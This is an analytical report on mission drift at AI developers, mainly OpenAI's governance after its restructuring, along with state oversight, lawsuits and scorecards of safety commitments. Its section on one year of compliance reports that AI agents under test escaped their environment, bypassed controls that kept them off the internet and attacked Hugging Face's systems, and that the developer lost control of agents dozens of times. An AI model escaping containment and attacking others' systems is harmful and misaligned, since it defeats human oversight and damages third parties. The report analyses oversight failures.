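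OpenAI's failure to give the Superalignment team its promised computing power shows why the boundary between safety and budget decisions matters. Directors may consider only the mission if dividing computing power between safety research and products is a safety decision, but they must also weigh shareholders' interests if it is a budget decision. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue for either reading. Lobbying raises the same problem, since a company might oppose a safety law mainly to save money. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the stricter duty doesn't explicitly cover lobbying.

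### Not For Private Gain's verdict

In November 2025 the coalition called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgments are reasonable, because the first compares the outcome with the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the second compares it with the 2019 structure, which put the mission before profit in every decision.

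The coalition worried most about the nonprofit losing control of AGI itself. *Not For Private Gain* describes this as commercial goals turning from a means into an end, which sociologists call goal displacement.

The effect on public oversight is less clear. Attorneys general supervise charities, not public benefit corporations, so their authority shrank when the nonprofit stopped managing the business. But they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask questions. The coalition thought this might produce more oversight in practice than the old structure had.

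Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying at the Musk trial in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted, which may mean that the company respects the committee, or only that the delays did it little harm. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long.

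### One year of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked whether OpenAI was keeping 20 commitments. It found that five were being kept and presumed that eight more were, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It listed three as "potentially noncompliant" and none as definitely broken. The table gives the findings most directly relevant to the nonprofit's control.

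| Commitment | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps its Class N powers | Compliant | It still holds the stock |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for oversight, and no chief executive |
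| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry |
| The company reports publicly every year | To be determined | No report yet |

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain assembles a damaging timeline from OpenAI's own disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

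This is strong evidence of poor supervision, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule, because that rule governs what directors may consider, and employees made the known decisions. If no director heard about the warnings, the oversight failed, but nobody on the board put shareholders first. If directors did hear and let the tests continue, their reasons would matter a great deal. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but what the committee knew beforehand is not public.

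The attack also showed that the committee's best-known power, halting a release, does nothing about a model that escapes before release. The committee can also review model development, but a few part-time directors can hardly follow experiments that run day and night. Taylor told the court in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may simply have been careless, but it is hard to reconcile with an agreement that makes a committee of the nonprofit responsible for checking the company's safety work.

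The coalition also criticised the Foundation's spending. In March the Foundation planned to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5 per cent of a stake then worth close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to pay out 5 per cent, or about $10 billion. The California agreement sets no minimum, so slow spending does not breach it.

One of the coalition's complaints was soon out of date, because on 9 September OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a second director serving only the nonprofit. The agreements had given it a year to do this, and the deadline was still seven weeks away, so *OpenAI Report Card* is ungenerous in calling the appointment a last-minute step.

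These assessments come from campaigners. Tyler Whitmer, who signed both of Not For Private Gain's assessments, now has a further interest as one of the lawyers behind Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Public Citizen is one of the plaintiffs. The compliance table is still useful because it separates what is known from what the coalition suspects.

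### California's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. It does not depend on the 2025 agreement, and California could bring either claim against a company that had never been a charity. The complaint's introduction does not mention the agreement, though it comes close to the agreement's subject when it accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

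Bonta may have chosen these laws for practical reasons. He would need evidence of what directors had in mind to prove a breach of the mission-only rule, whereas to prove deception he can compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what it did. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), for example, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

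The Unfair Competition Law also carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the Foundation and the company would owe about $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a business valued at more than $1 trillion. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta is also asking the court to make the defendants surrender any profits from the violations and to order changes to OpenAI's practices, which could matter more than the fines.

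In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. It also said the July attack had not affected its customers' data. The state's claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

OpenAI had promised Bonta's office "timely information about its operations", but the complaint alleges that it answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If this is true, the agreement and a year of scheduled meetings had not given the state reliable information about the company.

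A win for California would not prove that OpenAI has abandoned its mission, because even a company without a mission can deceive the public or create a nuisance. But evidence that OpenAI knowingly put growth ahead of safety would also help show a breach of the 2025 agreement.

### What a share sale would change

OpenAI has ruled out listing its shares in 2026. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns about AI safety, while earlier reports blamed weak markets. Giving up money for safety is some evidence that a company is committed to its purpose, but a company gives up little by postponing a sale that might have gone badly.

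A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N stock keeps its powers for as long as the nonprofit holds it, however many ordinary shares the company sells. If new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, the nonprofit's stake would fall from 26 to 23.4 per cent, and other investors would find it only slightly easier to remove a director. Not For Private Gain nevertheless asks OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. The nonprofit could agree to weaken its own stock, in which case California's agreement gives the state 21 days' notice but no explicit veto.

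Some critics now present the same control as a danger to investors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. Shareholders would then depend on directors chosen by an organisation with no money at stake. That might be better for the mission, since the Foundation would no longer lose billions by delaying a product.

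Aguilar and Bracy also warn that a court or regulator could order the company to give the nonprofit more shares, because no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit got fair value in 2025. Delaware hired Moelis to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement does not give the bank's conclusion, so the public can't tell whether the price was fair. Both belong to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, which campaigned against the restructuring, and do not speak for investors.

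In May 2026, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to examine OpenAI's filings closely. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports their view that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" because they hold pooled funds that would include OpenAI once it was listed. Their main worry was Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. They wanted full disclosure so that investors could decide for themselves.

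Private investors seem less worried, since they put billions more into OpenAI in November with the nonprofit's powers in place. That would make sense if they think a safety committee protects them from expensive disasters, but also if they expect it never to stop anything that matters.

A stock market listing could inform the public as well as investors about the nonprofit's powers. OpenAI would have to describe those powers in its prospectus, because a committee that can halt its main product is an obvious risk to shareholders. Investors would want to know which decisions count as "safety and security", and securities law might then require OpenAI to publish an answer, which two attorneys general did not require.

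## Criteria for telling drift from strategic change

Judges, regulators and scholars have each worked out part of a test for telling mission drift from strategic change, but nobody has published a complete one. The table combines their questions. "Synthesis" marks a question, or part of one, that is new in this report.

| Question | Origin | Evidence that answers it | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
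| What purpose did the organisation state, and to whom? | Charity law, organisation theory | Charters, tax filings and appeals to donors and recruits from before the change | Quoting a later mission statement as if it were the founding one |
| Did an end change, or only a means? | Charity law, sociology | What the founders said the disputed feature was for | Assuming that whatever the organisation did first was its purpose |
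| Did the facts change, and had the organisation said beforehand what would justify a change? | Charity law for the facts, synthesis for the advance notice | Dated records of what leaders knew, and exceptions written into the original promise | Treating a general right to revise as notice of a particular revision |
| Would a smaller change have served? | Charity law | Options the organisation rejected, and what it later managed without | Comparing the change only with doing nothing |
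| Could those charged with the mission refuse? | Organisation theory, the attorneys general's terms for OpenAI | Occasions when they did refuse, and what happened next | Relying on their formal powers |
| Who gained? | Charity and company law | Shareholdings, pay and contracts | Taking a gain as proof of a motive |
| What replaced the lost safeguard? | Synthesis | The old and new texts, compared clause by clause | Counting a new report or committee as an equal replacement |
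| What did later conduct show? | Studies of lenders and hospitals | Decisions in which the purpose and the money conflicted | Judging by decisions that served both |

If an organisation has replaced only a means of pursuing its purpose, the later questions help to show whether the new means serves that purpose as well as the old one did. If it has replaced the purpose itself, changed facts may excuse the decision, but the purpose has still changed. The answers therefore do not add up to a score.

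Courts and scholars differ over whose expectations count. The judges in *Queen of Angels* looked at the charity's articles and its statements to donors and the tax authorities. Grimes and colleagues argue more broadly that leaders who announce values also form an implicit contract with customers, suppliers and regulators. The wider view is more useful for judging drift. An email to a recruit may not bind anyone, but it is good evidence of the purpose leaders stated when they wanted someone to act on it.

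A change in the facts is a reason to drop a rule only if the rule no longer serves its purpose. xAI's draft safety framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. The thresholds were there to detect this kind of change, so the change was not a reason to drop them.

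At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to write safety frameworks. Under their pledge, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, their approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish their reasons. A company can satisfy that rule by giving any reason at all. Naming exceptions in advance is much more demanding. For example, if a laboratory says it will drop a test once two outside groups find that the test no longer identifies dangerous models, anyone can later check whether the groups found that.

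Ebrahim points to two other companies to show that OpenAI had alternatives to its 2025 restructuring. When Health Net, a Californian health insurer, gave up its nonprofit status in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a separate health foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer is a public benefit corporation that belongs to a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute. These cases show that a charity can hold far more of a business than the 26 per cent OpenAI's nonprofit kept. But neither company needed nearly as much capital as OpenAI, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI's investors would have accepted such terms.

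Varendh-Mansson and colleagues think a mission needs defenders, and the power to refuse provides them, but documents are a poor guide to whether that power is real. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for board oversight of risk because its framework lets the board reverse management's decisions. Yet in 2023 the board could not make its dismissal of Altman last. Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee had requested is better evidence on this question than the score or the framework.

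Announcements are just as unreliable on what replaced a lost safeguard. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks. One Google DeepMind threshold covered AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", but DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

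### Three decisions

By these criteria, OpenAI's creation of the capped-profit company in 2019 counts as a strategic change. Independence from investors was probably a means to its mission, the founders had learned how much computing would cost, and limits on profit and control by the nonprofit's board replaced donor funding as safeguards. The case is weaker because OpenAI had not said beforehand what would justify taking investors' money, and because Brockman, who helped make the decision, became extremely rich from it.

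Informed readers can still disagree about how much it matters that OpenAI removed the limits on profit in 2025. A critic can say that the 2019 decision created the investors and employee shareholders who had reason to want the limits removed. A defender can say that the 2019 directors aren't to blame for what others did six years later. It seems fairest to judge each decision by what the people making it knew, and then to judge the whole series separately. The series is much harder to defend than the 2019 decision alone, because OpenAI later gave up safeguards that had justified that decision.

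Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment does badly on the questions about advance notice and smaller changes. The removal did not meet the exception the company had named in 2023, and Anthropic could have made a smaller change by keeping a binding promise to pause briefly. On the question of refusal, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had no veto.

The replacements for the old commitments are harder to assess. By Zhu's count, Anthropic made 86 material changes in that revision. It weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Counting changes gives every commitment equal weight, but the new duty to publish Risk Reports could matter more than a dozen small deletions.

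None of this shows that Anthropic gave up its purpose, because the pause was a means of developing AI responsibly. Readers who accept these facts may still disagree about whether a pause by a single company reduces the danger, and about what "responsibly" means. Removing the pause changed only a means if "responsibly" means choosing whatever the company thinks will reduce risk, but it damaged the purpose itself if the word means accepting limits that the company cannot waive when they become burdensome.

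Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. The removal matched their prediction, but their explanation is less certain. Anthropic blamed its competitors, not its funders, and a company under either kind of pressure would have done much the same.

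MIRI's turn to communication is the easiest of the three to defend. MIRI replaced a means it thought had failed, and nobody obviously profited. The question about refusal is of little use here because the leaders who wanted the change were also responsible for the mission. A smaller change was possible, as the dissenting staff member pointed out. Donors who gave specifically for mathematical research may reasonably feel let down. Others may think MIRI chose the wrong strategy, but a wrong strategy is not necessarily mission drift.

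The three results also show that the test favours vague organisations if outsiders penalise only broken conditions. Anthropic looks worst on advance notice partly because it had written down what would excuse a change, while OpenAI and MIRI had not. An organisation that never said what would justify a change should get no credit for avoiding a breach.

### Missions that fit almost any conduct

The most serious difficulty with these questions is that outsiders can't use a mission to detect drift if it is compatible with both a decision and its opposite. For example, OpenAI can say that it benefits humanity by withholding a model, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019, and by giving models away, as it did in 2025, and both claims may be true.

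Some corporate missions are much easier to test than others. Grimes and colleagues quote the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb's mission to "discover, develop, and deliver innovative medicines" for serious diseases. If the company closed its laboratories and sold only shampoo, it would clearly have departed from that mission. They also quote Citigroup's mission to "responsibly provide financial services that enable growth and economic progress", which hardly any ordinary bank loan would contradict.

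Even a vague mission can expose an organisation to criticism when the people it concerns can see the results for themselves. The airline JetBlue described its mission as "bringing humanity back to air travel". Passengers who thought it had treated them badly could object without a definition of humanity, and the episode cost the company close to $30 million. This check is weaker for AGI, because most of the people it is meant to benefit may not learn whether it does until long after the important decisions are made. A company can also rewrite a broad mission when its conduct attracts criticism, as Facebook did when it moved from making the world "more open and connected" to building community.

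One criterion is whether a company has kept its specific promises. Outsiders can often check this because such promises have definite wording and dates. But a company that promises nothing can't fail this test, and the promises that are easiest to check, such as publishing a document by a certain date, may matter least to the company's purpose.

Another remedy is to judge an organisation by what it told donors and staff. This test covers informal assurances, such as the impression Anthropic gave that it would not release the most capable models, and identifies people with a real grievance. But organisations tell different people different things. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 for its openness and someone who joined in 2022 to build products could hold it to contradictory missions. The test also leaves out the rest of humanity, whom the mission is meant to benefit.

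Spending is useful evidence because the company has to give something up, but the loan-size studies showed how easily an average can mislead, and labels can mislead too. Suppose a company devotes 10 per cent of its computing power to "safety". If seven of those ten points go on tests it would run anyway to keep customers from seeing offensive answers, only the other three reflect work for its mission. Accounts also leave out income that a company gives up for its mission. When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, it lost potential business, and that loss wouldn't appear in any safety budget.

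Promises are the best starting point of the three kinds of evidence, because they are the hardest to reinterpret later. Leaders' statements to donors and staff then help to show which promises were central to the purpose, and spending shows whether the company paid to keep them. It would help even more if companies said in advance what conduct they would regard as a betrayal. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival comes fairly close to doing this.

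Recent proposals for a coordinated pause are much less definite. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option in 2026, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### How outsiders score promise-keeping

The most direct study of compliance concerns commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored sixteen companies. A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item required. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, Anthropic scored 80 per cent and Apple scored lowest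 with 13 per cent.

Their method gives companies no credit for practices they don't disclose. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights from theft, but some of them may have had good security that they sensibly kept private. Vague commitments raised other scores. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no images or audio got full marks for labelling them. Two people scored every item independently and agreed about 76 per cent of the time before discussing their differences, so even yes-or-no items required a lot of judgment.

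Stelling and colleagues rated companies' promises rather than their conduct, comparing twelve safety frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and the median company 18. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately ambitious, but a company that copied the best-scoring clause on each criterion from its rivals would have reached 54. The ratings cover Anthropic's policy before the company removed the pause commitment. The researchers disclose that their employer, the nonprofit SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

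The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers wider safety practice. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and graded them against absolute standards, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

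Anthropic ranked first in the index despite its retreat. The grades measure how careful a company is, not how much it has changed, so a company could drift far from a high standard and still outrank one that never had any standards. The institute relies heavily on company disclosures and campaigns on AI risk. One of its graders, Stuart Russell, testified for Musk against OpenAI.

Trackers are more useful for studying drift because they record changes over time. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* checked the terms of 48 AI services twice a day from September 2023 to December 2025. Automatic checks can catch an edit that nobody announced, but a person still has to decide whether it matters. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit, tracked the promises made in Seoul and found that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept them by the deadline. It also keeps a log of edits to AI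 companies' policies.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would have learned of each material change. xAI explained none of its four revisions. In the other eight, the reader would not have learned of 64 per cent of the changes, or 30 per cent if a mention of the general subject counts. Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

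Zhu's finding that 75 per cent of changes weakened or removed a commitment leaves out commitments that were new in the later version. Once those are included, companies strengthened or added about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or moved 230, so the count alone doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Zhu was also the only human who coded the changes. The other coders were Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, and they often disagreed with him about whether an explanation identified a change fully or only in part.

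Companies' explanations of their changes still have gaps that matter for the law. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the developer does not have to list what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, with the direction of each change. A marked-up copy would be enough. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the revision that removed the pause commitment.

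### Why a broken promise is not the same as drift

An organisation can drift without breaking a promise. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business, which would have been one of the strongest cases of drift in the industry had it gone ahead. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments up to the end of that month, and OpenAI scored highest. Those commitments covered matters such as security testing and the labelling of AI-generated images, but not who controls the company.

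Breaking a promise can also serve the purpose behind it. Suppose a company had promised to use the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models outgrew. Relying on those tests alone would protect nobody, so replacing them with slower, better ones would make the company's models safer, even though it would break the promise.

A breach is stronger evidence of drift if the promise had started to cost the company money and nothing comparable took its place.
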